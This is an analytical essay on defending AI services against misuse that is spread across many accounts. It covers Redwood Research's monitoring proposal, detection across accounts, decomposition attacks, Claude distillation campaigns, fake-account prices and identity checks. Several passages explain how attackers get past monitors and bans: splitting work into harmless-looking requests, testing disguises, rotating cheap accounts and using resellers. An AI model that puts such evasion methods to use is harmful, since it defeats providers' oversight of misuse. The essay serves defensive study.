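Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten improves the ratio of attackers to honest customers among flagged accounts tenfold, while catching every attacker hardly changes it. Automatically banning every flagged account would ban 105 honest customers for each attacker, so the provider needs a second check. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each flagged account at $100 an hour, the review costs about $168,000, or roughly $1,800 for each attacker caught.

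Evidence from many requests can show that an account is probably malicious, even when few accounts are. Suppose attackers send a certain kind of request twice as often as honest users do. One such request raises the odds that an account is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, which is too low to justify acting against it. But if each request counts as independent evidence, 17 of them multiply the odds by about 131,000 and make the account more likely malicious than not. An attacker who spreads the same 17 requests over 17 accounts leaves the odds for each account at 2 in 100,000.

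### Catching the attacker before the project is finished

Redwood Research argues that a provider can prevent catastrophic misuse with models that anyone can jailbreak, as long as attackers need many requests and the provider catches them before they finish. If the monitor catches each harmful request with probability c, and the project takes m requests, then

**chance of catching the attacker in time = 1 − (1 − c)^m**

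If a monitor catches 5% of harmful requests and an attacker makes 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 99.4%. A monitor that misses 95% of harmful requests would therefore be good enough. The proposal sets the monitor's sensitivity so that human experts review the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a separate biology service. An attacker with many accounts weakens most of the premises behind this argument.

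The argument assumes that the project takes many requests. Redwood assumes at least hundreds for a biological weapon, but acknowledges that the argument changes if 1 to 30 very good answers are enough. The chance of catching at least one request falls to 79% with 30 requests and 40% with 10. Using more accounts doesn't reduce the number of answers an attacker needs, so it doesn't weaken this assumption. But dividing the work into harmless-looking parts makes each request harder to catch. If the provider has a 0.5% chance of catching each request, it has only a 39% chance of catching at least one in 100.

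Each request must also give the provider a new chance to catch the attacker. If one disguise fools the monitor every time, the attacker is no more likely to be caught on the hundredth request than on the first. Redwood proposes using several different monitoring models and banning people before they can find a disguise that gets past all of them. But someone with spare accounts can keep testing disguises after each ban.

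The argument depends most on the premise that catching the attacker once ends the project. Suppose instead that the attacker keeps the answers already received and continues from another account that the provider can't link to the first. If each of 100 requests has a 5% chance of being caught, the attacker's chance of finishing is as follows.

| Accounts available | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
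| 1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 6 | 62% |
| 10 | 97% |

Ten accounts turn near-certain failure into near-certain success, with no change in the monitor. This is why the proposal requires passports.

Finally, there must be few attackers. Redwood considers the objection that if more than 200 people try, one may succeed by luck. With 200 attackers and one account each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Redwood replies that the provider could shut down the service or greatly strengthen monitoring once the FBI had more than three open investigations. That works if the provider can count attackers, but without identity checks it can't tell whether ten banned accounts belong to ten people or to one. One person would be more dangerous than ten working separately, because they could combine the answers from all ten accounts.

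Redwood doubts that a provider could demand identification from everyone who uses its main model, which is the one hackers would misuse, so it aims only to limit the damage from cybercrime. It suggests that keeping damage below $100 million might only require keeping harmful requests below about 100,000. The provider would estimate the number of these requests and introduce identity checks if the likely damage became too great.

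### Looking across accounts

If an attacker uses many accounts, a monitor can group requests by content instead of by account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. When several moderately suspicious requests accumulate in one group, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few requests need this slow step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

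The researchers tested the new monitor on hacking tasks divided among separate accounts and hidden in harmless traffic. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks while wrongly refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% while wrongly refusing a similar share. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, with 1.5% of harmless conversations refused. Both monitors caught a smaller share of attacks when there was more harmless traffic, and in real use harmless conversations would outnumber harmful ones by far more than 100 to 1. If the same 1.5% applied to the 10 million accounts in the base-rate example, the monitor would wrongly flag about 150,000 of them.

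Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, using 1,159 user identities. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreakers, because they tried variations of the same prompt from one account after another. A provider that compares content across accounts can therefore still link a new account to an attacker's earlier attempts.

Grouping by content has a limit that better AI can't remove, because honest people ask for the same things. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove this for attackers whose accounts the provider can't connect. Suppose a project has several necessary parts, and that for every attacker who requests the rarest one, 50 honest users request it too. If nothing distinguishes them, the provider has to block all 50 to be sure of stopping the attacker. Blocking half of them stops the attacker half the time.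 For an attacker who tries once,

**chance that the attack succeeds = 1 − B/D**

where D is the number of honest requests for the rarest part and B is the number of those that the provider blocks, on average.

The provider does much better if honest users keep the same recognisable accounts, because it can then treat newcomers with more suspicion. In the researchers' data, stopping every one-attempt attack in this case meant blocking 0.8% of honest requests for the same parts, compared with 17.5% when honest users also appeared under new, unlinkable accounts. But even with recognisable accounts, attackers who could retry succeeded 37% of the time within two attempts and 92% within sixteen. Attackers learn from each refusal what gets through, while the provider doesn't find out whether it refused the right person.

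Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks within those limits. One of the ten was *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier system from some of the same researchers, which tracks apparent intent in traffic that the provider can't trace to users. It had beaten three other defences in its original tests. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the TwinGate settings that had any useful effect while blocking few honest requests for the same parts also blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic.

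The tasks were synthetic, and the proof assumes that attackers leave no traces connecting their accounts. The researchers conclude that the provider needs evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, or a way to make new identities harder for attackers to obtain.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

Real operations can leave a lot of evidence of that kind. In the largest public case of misuse across many accounts, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, February 2026).

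| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, with request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

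The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The prompts also looked ordinary. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. This is a Sybil attack run as a business, and it weakens both kinds of monitoring. Each account's history is too short and varied to look suspicious, and banning one account removes less than 0.01% of the network.

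But copying a model takes an enormous amount of similar data, and the more a copier collects, the more its accounts resemble one another. A higher base rate of malicious accounts also makes each flag more likely to be correct. If 24,000 of 10 million accounts were malicious, the detector from the earlier example would flag about 22,800 of them and 10,000 honest ones, or more than two malicious accounts for each honest one. A small group that wants 100 answers about a pathogen produces neither the volume nor the repetition, so success against copiers is weak evidence that the same methods would catch such a group.

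The detection wasn't especially quick either. The companies got the 16 million answers, and MiniMax is the only one Anthropic says it caught before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The campaigns later grew much larger. The one that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That's about 860 a day per account, more than the average account made over an entire earlier campaign. Anthropic was able to tie the accounts to a single operation because they all used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, as Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de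 usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports.

Moonshot allegedly used a method that is harder to spot, passing its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. It relied on 5,380 accounts and relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. That is about six a day per account if spread evenly, and the requests looked like those of real users because real users had written them. In an interview reported in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, named two warning signs: accounts that send thousands of requests instead of dozens, and many new accounts appearing at once. An account that sends six requests a day doesn't show the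 first sign.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and argues for restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic has not published the underlying records. But US agencies have made similar accusations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies and said the campaigns also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok. China has rejected the allegations.

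### Making the data harder to collect

By October 2026 Anthropic had cut the data that copiers harvested by about 90% to 99%, according to early evidence in its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). It concentrated on protecting Claude's written reasoning, the most valuable material for training another model. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, usage caps and bans. Limiting what one account can do with another's data works even when the provider doesn't know that both belong to the same attacker.

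Anthropic also began charging for some blocked requests in September. If a blocked request costs as much as an answered one, and only 1 in 100 of a copier's requests is answered, each answer costs the copier 100 times the normal price. An honest customer who has 0.1% of requests wrongly blocked pays about 0.1% more. Few safeguards raise costs so much more for attackers than for honest customers, and this one affects anyone who searches by trial and error.

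The classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but the safeguards also affect honest customers in other ways. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to rewrite software to suit the new restrictions. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start, and gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It doesn't know how long the measures will keep working.

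Copiers have also been avoiding the provider entirely by buying records of conversations from people with legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The provider then has no fraudulent account to find, because the customer who sold the conversation obtained it legitimately.

### What providers gain by sharing evidence

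A provider sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. An attacker could ask one company's model for half of a project and another's for the rest, and neither company's records would show the whole project. Proxy services also spread their traffic across cloud platforms that resell the same model.

Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and says industry partners confirmed some of its attributions because they had seen the same actors on their own services. An indicator might be a network address or a payment method. If two companies each hold weak evidence against the same payment card, together they may have enough to act. If one company has already linked a card to fraud, another can investigate on the first day, without first gathering its own evidence. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to resell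 access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so evidence found by either company could help the other.

Sharing indicators between companies can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags someone, that person could lose access to several providers, with no obvious place to appeal. Companies can reduce that risk by treating another company's indicator as a reason to review an account rather than ban it.

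### The privacy cost of keeping data

A monitor can only combine requests that the provider has kept. Anthropic keeps traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, and a patient attacker can spread requests over a longer period. In the example where 17 suspicious requests made an account more likely malicious than not, someone who sent one every two days would never have more than 15 stored, so the odds that the account was malicious would stay at about 1 in 3.

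Keeping data longer would close that gap but expose every customer to more risk from leaks, legal demands and employee snooping. A provider could delete the text and keep only the suspicion scores. That would preserve the running total, but a reviewer couldn't check the scores, and the provider couldn't search old conversations for a jailbreak it learned about later. The 30-request collection in the 2025 benchmark is a compromise because it keeps the text of only the most suspicious requests.

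Linking accounts takes more personal data than judging requests does. Payment details, network addresses and activity times can reveal that one operator runs 20,000 accounts, but they can also tie a whistleblower's anonymous account to a named employee. Because false positives outnumber attackers, most of the people whose conversations reviewers read will have done nothing wrong. Redwood Research suggests removing some personal information before review, but thinks providers should tell customers to expect no privacy when they use powerful models, much as they would expect none in an email to a contractor.

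Some people never get that warning. The questions that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly relayed to Claude contained sensitive material, including working passwords for a Russian government database. The people who typed those questions thought they were using a Chinese service, so they had no reason to read Anthropic's privacy policy.

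## The price of a new account after a ban

A banned attacker who wants to continue has to get another account. The decision rule counts this expense as A, the cost of accounts for each use of a jailbreak. Over a whole operation, the accounts cost about

**a × f/k**

a is the price of a replacement account, f is the number of flags the operation receives, and k is the number an account receives before the provider bans it. Dividing the total by the number of uses gives A.

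If each account is banned after 5 flags, an operation that draws 100,000 flags uses up 20,000 accounts. Replacing them costs $6,000 at 30 cents each, or $400,000 at $20 each. UK AISI ran its automated search on accounts exempt from bans. If a criminal ran a similar search without that exemption and drew 100,000 flags, the accounts would cost far more than the few hundred dollars spent on queries, even at 30 cents each.

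An honest customer pays for an account once, while an attacker pays again after every ban. At $20 per account, an attacker who goes through 20,000 accounts pays $400,000, and the provider doesn't have to know in advance who the attackers are. But 10 million honest customers would together pay $200 million, 500 times as much as the attacker, so it matters whether they get the money back or receive something for it.

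Account prices matter most when each use is worth little. If each of the imaginary criminal's uses is flagged once and an account lasts for five flags, a $20 account adds only $4 per use. This criminal would not switch to the alternative until A rose from $100 to $350, which would take accounts costing $1,750 each. A spammer who earns a few cents per message would give up at a much lower account price.

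The provider can also ban people after fewer flags. Banning at the first flag instead of the fifth raises the attacker's costs by the same amount as a fivefold rise in the account price, but it also bans many more honest customers. If honest accounts receive an average of 0.5 false flags each, at random, a five-flag limit bans about 1 in 5,800 of them, and a one-flag limit bans 39%. In practice, false flags fall mostly on people such as security researchers, who would suffer under either limit.

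### Why disposable identities burden newcomers

Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined how a network of strangers' computers could tell whether two participants were really the same computer. Without a trusted authority, the only direct test is to set a task that one computer couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

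Douceur proved that a computer with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass this test as ten participants. If the network tests newcomers at different times, one computer can reuse the same resources for each test and pass as any number of participants. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since a large enough group of fake members can vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a central authority that vouches for each participant can prevent Sybil attacks.

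Sign-up tests for AI services have the same weakness, because an attacker can open accounts one after another with the same computer. A provider can't see who is behind its accounts, so it relies on phone companies, banks and governments to vouch for people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that somebody still has to make sure, usually by hand or in person, that each person gets only one identity, and has to cancel stolen identities.

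*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how disposable identities harm everyone else. Players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

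If identities are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so everyone cooperates and averages 1 point. If new identities are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The other players then have to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again, and the average falls to about

**1 − α/(2 − α)**

With 10% turnover, this is 0.95 points. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. The missing 5% is lost because people can discard their identities, and most of the loss falls on real newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

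An entry fee can replace this bad treatment, but it affects rich and poor people differently. Suppose a rich player cares about money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Cheating once gains 1 point, so a fee that deters the rich player must be worth more than 1 point to them, and therefore more than 100 points to the poor player. With 10% turnover, the average player stays for ten rounds and earns at most 10 points from cooperating, so a fee that stops rich cheats also shuts out honest poor players. Similarly, a state-backed hacking group can easily pay $20, but that may be too much for a student in a poor country.

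Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can get only once for a given service. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the identifier without seeing it, much as someone might sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A provider could then ban a person permanently without learning their name. People could sell their identifiers, but an attacker who needed 20,000 would have to find 20,000 people willing to sell theirs. Mistaken bans would also be permanent, so the provider would need a good appeals process.

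### What fake accounts sell for

Many websites text a code to new users to check that they have a phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers receive these codes for people opening fake accounts. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured what these vendors charge.

The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index tracks daily prices for account verifications on more than 500 platforms. Its researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and selected a few that publish both prices and stock. The index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer. A typical verification costs around 50 cents, according to the index's *Methodology*, but prices vary widely.

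| Country | Average price, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. Prices are low elsewhere partly because a vendor can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms, recover the card's cost on popular services, and sell the remaining verifications for very little.

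Prices also depend on the platform. A verification costs an average of 8 cents for Meta and 10 cents for X, but $1.02 for WhatsApp and 89 cents for Telegram. Users of the two messaging apps can see each other's phone numbers, so someone trying to influence people in a particular country needs a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where a fake account from one country works as well in another.

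AI services are more like Facebook in that other users don't see a customer's number, so an attacker can use one from the cheapest country the provider accepts. Verifying the 20,000 accounts in the earlier example would cost $98,600 with Japanese numbers but only $2,000 with British ones. A provider could reject numbers from countries where verification is cheap, but that would also turn away the honest people who live there.

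The index lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell verifications, but neither its methodology nor the university's summary gives a price for AI accounts. The price of a verification is also only part of the price of a new account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents per attempt, with no refunds, each success cost $1.24 with the first vendor and 29 cents with the second. Platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers, so reliable vendors need physical SIM cards and large banks of phones. Some platforms also use other checks. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* describes a test in which Facebook blocked every newly created fake account, while Bluesky had no barriers.

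Governments can reduce the supply of phone numbers. The UK banned SIM farms in April 2025. Russia has banned registering accounts for other people, which led vendors to stop selling Russian verifications by September 2025. But vendors in Russia still sell verifications for other countries, so a national ban may simply move the trade.

### Ways to raise the price

| Check | What a replacement costs an attacker | What it costs an honest user | How attackers get around it |
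|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Usually cents, sometimes a few dollars | A minute or two, and some privacy | Renting numbers |
| Payment card | Another card, because a reused one links the accounts | Exclusion of people without a card | Using stolen or disposable cards |
| Identity document | Another person's identity or a convincing forgery | Privacy, and exclusion of people without accepted documents | Borrowing, buying or stealing identities |
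| Refundable deposit | The whole deposit | Temporary loss of the money, or permanent loss after a mistaken ban | Paying with someone else's money |
| Delayed privileges | A wait, or a stock of older accounts | Restrictions in the first weeks | Preparing accounts in advance |
| Vetted access | Another credible professional record | An application, with possible delay or rejection | Stealing accounts or recruiting insiders |

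A deposit costs an honest customer far less than a fee of the same size, while a banned attacker loses the same amount either way. If the provider holds $20 for six months and then returns it, an honest customer who could have earned 5% a year loses 50 cents in interest. A banned attacker loses the full $20, or 40 times as much. Friedman and Resnick point out that deposits need an authority to decide who has misbehaved. An AI company can do this, but it would profit from every mistaken ban unless it gave the seized deposits to someone else.

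Making newcomers wait is less efficient because nobody gains from the lost time. It also does little on its own if accounts are cheap. If a service has a 30-day wait and each of an attacker's accounts lasts one day, the attacker needs 30 accounts waiting for every one in use. At 30 cents per account, that ties up only $9. The wait is more useful for giving the provider a month to notice that someone opened all these accounts together.

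Attackers can always get more phone numbers from a SIM farm, but it is harder to find more people whose identity documents they can use. If the provider keeps a record of the documents used for banned accounts, each ban uses up one identity. Replacements may then become more expensive as the attacker runs out of people willing to lend their documents.

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026 for certain capabilities and for users it selects. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* reports that these users submit a government photo ID and a live selfie, which a company called Persona compares. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that Persona holds the ID and selfie, and that fraud-prevention companies may use the data only for verification and preventing fraud. Digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs don't qualify, so some honest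 people will fail the check.

Checking documents only after a flag can solve much of the problem with a strict limit. An honest customer can show a passport and continue, while an attacker who won't show one has to abandon the account, as if the provider had banned it at the first flag. In the earlier example, the 39% of honest customers who drew at least one false flag would face an identity check instead of a ban. The attacker would still get some answers before the first flag, so this approach is a poor fit for subjects where a single answer is dangerous.

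### Vetted access for sensitive work

OpenAI, like Anthropic, reserves some of its most capable security tools for vetted users. It says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organisation, security skills and planned defensive work, and approval is not automatic. Redwood Research's proposed biology service takes the same approach. Vetting can make it very hard to return after a ban, because a banned attacker needs a new professional history as well as a new account.

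Providers disagree about how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. A larger group includes more defenders but also gives thieves more accounts to target. If each account has a 0.1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 4% with 40 accounts and 99% with 5,000. An organisation can have many users, however, which narrows the gap between the two companies. If 40 organisations have 50 users each, the chance is 86%.

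Account theft matters more as identity checks improve, because a thief who takes over a verified account doesn't have to pass them. Since September 1, 2026, individuals in OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential stored on a physical device, or drop back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A stolen password is useless without the device. Clauday's *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys. The Trusted Access Tier Just Got Operational* gives a discounted price of $68 for two keys, a small expense for a professional. The keys don't stop insiders from misusing or renting out their own access.

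### Resold and stolen access

Many attackers never open an account but buy access from resellers, such as the proxy services that sold access to Claude. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login software company Okta, found resellers offering discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions to AI services. Many of the resellers' customers have no criminal purpose and want a lower price or live where the provider doesn't sell its models.

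One reseller, Poison Claude, advertised that it collected accounts with free promotional credit and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users. If a service of that size lost a $20 account and split the cost among its customers, each would pay about 2 cents. Customers might not notice the ban, because the reseller can send their next request through another account.

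Free credit can make the price of a new account negative. In July 2026 Amazon offered new cloud customers $100 in credit that they could spend on AI models. If a reseller spends $1 opening an account and sells the credit for 10% of its face value, it makes $9. A ban after the sale costs the reseller nothing, and free credit on the next account covers the cost of opening it. Withholding free credit until a customer has passed a stronger check might therefore deter more abuse than banning accounts faster.

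Free software can already switch between accounts on AI services. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied 513 open-source projects that turn free AI services into programming interfaces for other software. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93% of the projects were created in 2026. The researchers traced 1,588 routes from these projects to a model and found that 19% supported choosing among accounts or rotating through them. This lets an operator with several accounts get more than one person's free allowance.

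Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved, and 35 restricted using multiple accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly. These terms give a provider grounds for a ban but don't make the next account more expensive. Some services also offer free access without an account, so there is no account to ban. The study doesn't show how many people use the projects for harmful purposes, but it suggests that an attacker needs little skill to automate switching from one account to the next.

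A buyer who uses a reseller risks losing the service or getting worse performance than advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time of writing. The team tested three popular services in detail. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The team also checked whether 24 model connections behaved like the advertised model, and 46% failed. A failed check doesn't prove that the reseller substituted a cheaper model, but the buyer is clearly not getting the same performance.

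For the imaginary criminal, a reseller might reduce A from $100 to almost nothing. But if 46% of purchases were useless, the expected gain would fall from $1,000 to about $540 per use. Subtracting the remaining $250 in costs would leave about $290, less than the $400 from the alternative. A careful criminal could avoid much of this loss by testing a service before relying on it. Using a reseller is still a serious risk for anyone planning a crime, because the reseller can read everything its customers type and may keep or sell it.

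When an attacker uses a stolen account, the victim rather than the attacker pays the bills and suffers the ban. Stolen accounts may not last long, though. One seller told Okta that an account opened for the purpose was better than a hacked one because the provider was less likely to close it. The seller wanted $40 for a trial account on a video service but was running a scam, so the price isn't good evidence of what such accounts are worth.

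Okta recommends replacing permanent access keys, which anyone can copy and resell, with credentials that expire quickly. It also recommends requiring passkeys at sign-up and says it hasn't seen them in any fraudulent sign-up campaign it tracks. That could mean passkeys stop fraud, or that attackers haven't yet needed them because other checks are easier to pass. Okta accepts that passkeys won't stop a determined person from opening an account by hand.

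### Charging for every request

If bans are too easy to escape, a provider could charge for each request, so that switching accounts doesn't help. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a version of this for email, now called proof-of-work, in which the sender's computer must solve a puzzle before sending each message. A few seconds of work would hardly bother someone sending ten emails, but a spammer sending millions would have to pay for a lot of computing. The recipient could check each solution almost instantly.

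Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated in 2004 how difficult the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 as income. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, at which price 2,000 emails would bring in the necessary $2. To keep each computer below that number, a puzzle would have to take

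**86,400 seconds per day ÷ 2,000 emails = 43.2 seconds**

An average honest computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which left a 33-fold margin below 2,000. But spammers would buy computers that solved the puzzles perhaps four times as fast, which would reduce the margin to about 8-fold.

Hijacked computers make the problem worse, because the spammer pays for neither the machine nor the electricity. If spammers controlled a million of them, each would have to be limited to 250 emails a day to keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, and an average honest computer would spend nearly six hours a day on its 60 emails. Many people and businesses send far more than the average. Using records from a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton concluded that the puzzles would prevent a significant number of legitimate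 senders from continuing as before.

Proof-of-work still has supporters. Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, combine its puzzles with decoys, delays and padded responses to protect internet-connected devices such as sensors. They calculate that an attack costs the attacker 29,000 times as much as it costs the defender. In tests on 20 devices, the ratio averaged 180 to 1.

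Nearly all of the attacker's cost in this calculation is waiting time, which the researchers price at $50 an hour. They also made two arithmetic errors. By their own formula, the computation costs $0.32, not the reported $3.20, and the waiting costs $1,444, not $144. Correcting the errors makes the ratio even higher, but only if someone loses $50 for every hour a program waits. An attacker can do something else while the program runs, and without the waiting time the attacker pays only $0.32. The defender's cost in the researchers' password-guessing test was $0.82, so the defender would spend more than the attacker.

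Delays can still be useful because they give the defender longer to respond. The paper also acknowledges that its method isn't enough against states with large networks of hijacked computers. Honest devices avoid most of the burden by presenting a certificate instead of solving the puzzles, so the system's fairness depends on recognising honest users, which proof-of-work was supposed to make unnecessary.

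### Prices that rise with suspicion

A provider could spare most honest users by charging extra only for suspicious requests. Gardner-Stephen proposed something similar for email in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, with puzzles only for messages that a spam filter flagged as suspicious. If a filter charges for 95% of attackers' messages and 0.1% of honest ones, an attacker pays 950 times as much per message on average as an honest user. Anthropic's charge for some blocked requests is a simple version of this approach.

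The price could also rise with each flag. Suppose a provider charges 2 cents for an account's first flagged request and doubles the price each time. The tenth would cost about $10 and the twentieth more than $10,000. Someone searching for a jailbreak by trial and error would soon run out of money, while a customer wrongly flagged once would pay only 2 cents.

But a new account would start again at 2 cents, so the rising price accomplishes little unless accounts are also hard to replace. The attacker would switch as soon as switching became cheaper. With 30-cent accounts, the best strategy is to make three flagged requests on each before abandoning it, which costs 44 cents including the account, or about 15 cents per request. With $20 accounts, the best strategy is to make eight requests on each, at an average of $3.14. A search that draws 640 flags would therefore cost about $94 with the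 cheap accounts and $2,008 with the expensive ones, compared with $12.80 at a flat price of 2 cents.

Honest specialists would lose the most. A penetration tester or virologist might be wrongly flagged dozens of times a month, and doubling prices would quickly make the service too expensive for them to use. The provider could exempt people it has vetted, but anyone without a recognised employer would still face the higher prices. Charging for suspicious requests also gives the provider a financial reason to flag more requests. If an answer could help someone kill many people, the provider should refuse to give it at any price, because a wealthy attacker could pay.

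## Attackers who switch to another model

The decision rule compares what an attacker gains from a protected model with W, the net value of the best alternative. Since an attacker can always switch to that alternative, a safeguard can never cost them more than the difference between the two. The imaginary criminal makes $650 per use with the protected model and $400 with the best alternative, so a safeguard can cost them at most $250 per use.

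An attacker blocked by one model could turn to another company's model, an open-weight model, a hired human or an ordinary tool, and only the best of these alternatives matters. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers can shop around, so someone who can't break Claude Fable 5 could spend about $58 on breaking Grok 4.5. Someone looking for the Log4Shell flaw can use an ordinary scanner. The bioweapons team in Redwood Research's proposal has much worse options, since no human expert would agree to advise it. Safeguards can therefore hinder that team far more than they hinder a scammer.

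### When a second model is enough

Suppose two criminals consider using the same protected model. One wants to write scam messages, which an open-weight model does nearly as well. The other wants to break into a well-defended network, and only the protected model is capable enough. Getting past its safeguards would cost each of them $300 per use, including the search for a jailbreak, the accounts and the risk of punishment. The provider then doubles that cost to $600. All values are invented.

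| Per use | Scam messages | Network break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain with the protected model | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Model fees and labour | $50 | $50 |
| Net gain with the original safeguards | $650 | $650 |
| Net gain with doubled safeguards | $350 | $350 |
| Net gain with an open-weight model | $700 | None, because it fails |
| Best alternative (W) | $700 | $400 |
| Choice before the change | Open-weight model | Protected model |
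| Choice after the change | Open-weight model | The $400 alternative |

Doubling the safeguards doesn't affect the scammer or the scammer's victims, although it may cause more false positives for honest customers. It does stop the break-in, but if the $400 alternative is another crime, the safeguards have prevented only part of the harm.

Tests of hacking ability have produced examples of both situations. The Israeli company A Security had seven models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found 93% of them at $0.81 per flaw. The five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, found fewer and cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per flaw. These prices leave out part of the cost of a full scan, and the test didn't include Claude. Even so, an attacker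 who wants flaws of this kind has little reason to jailbreak a model.

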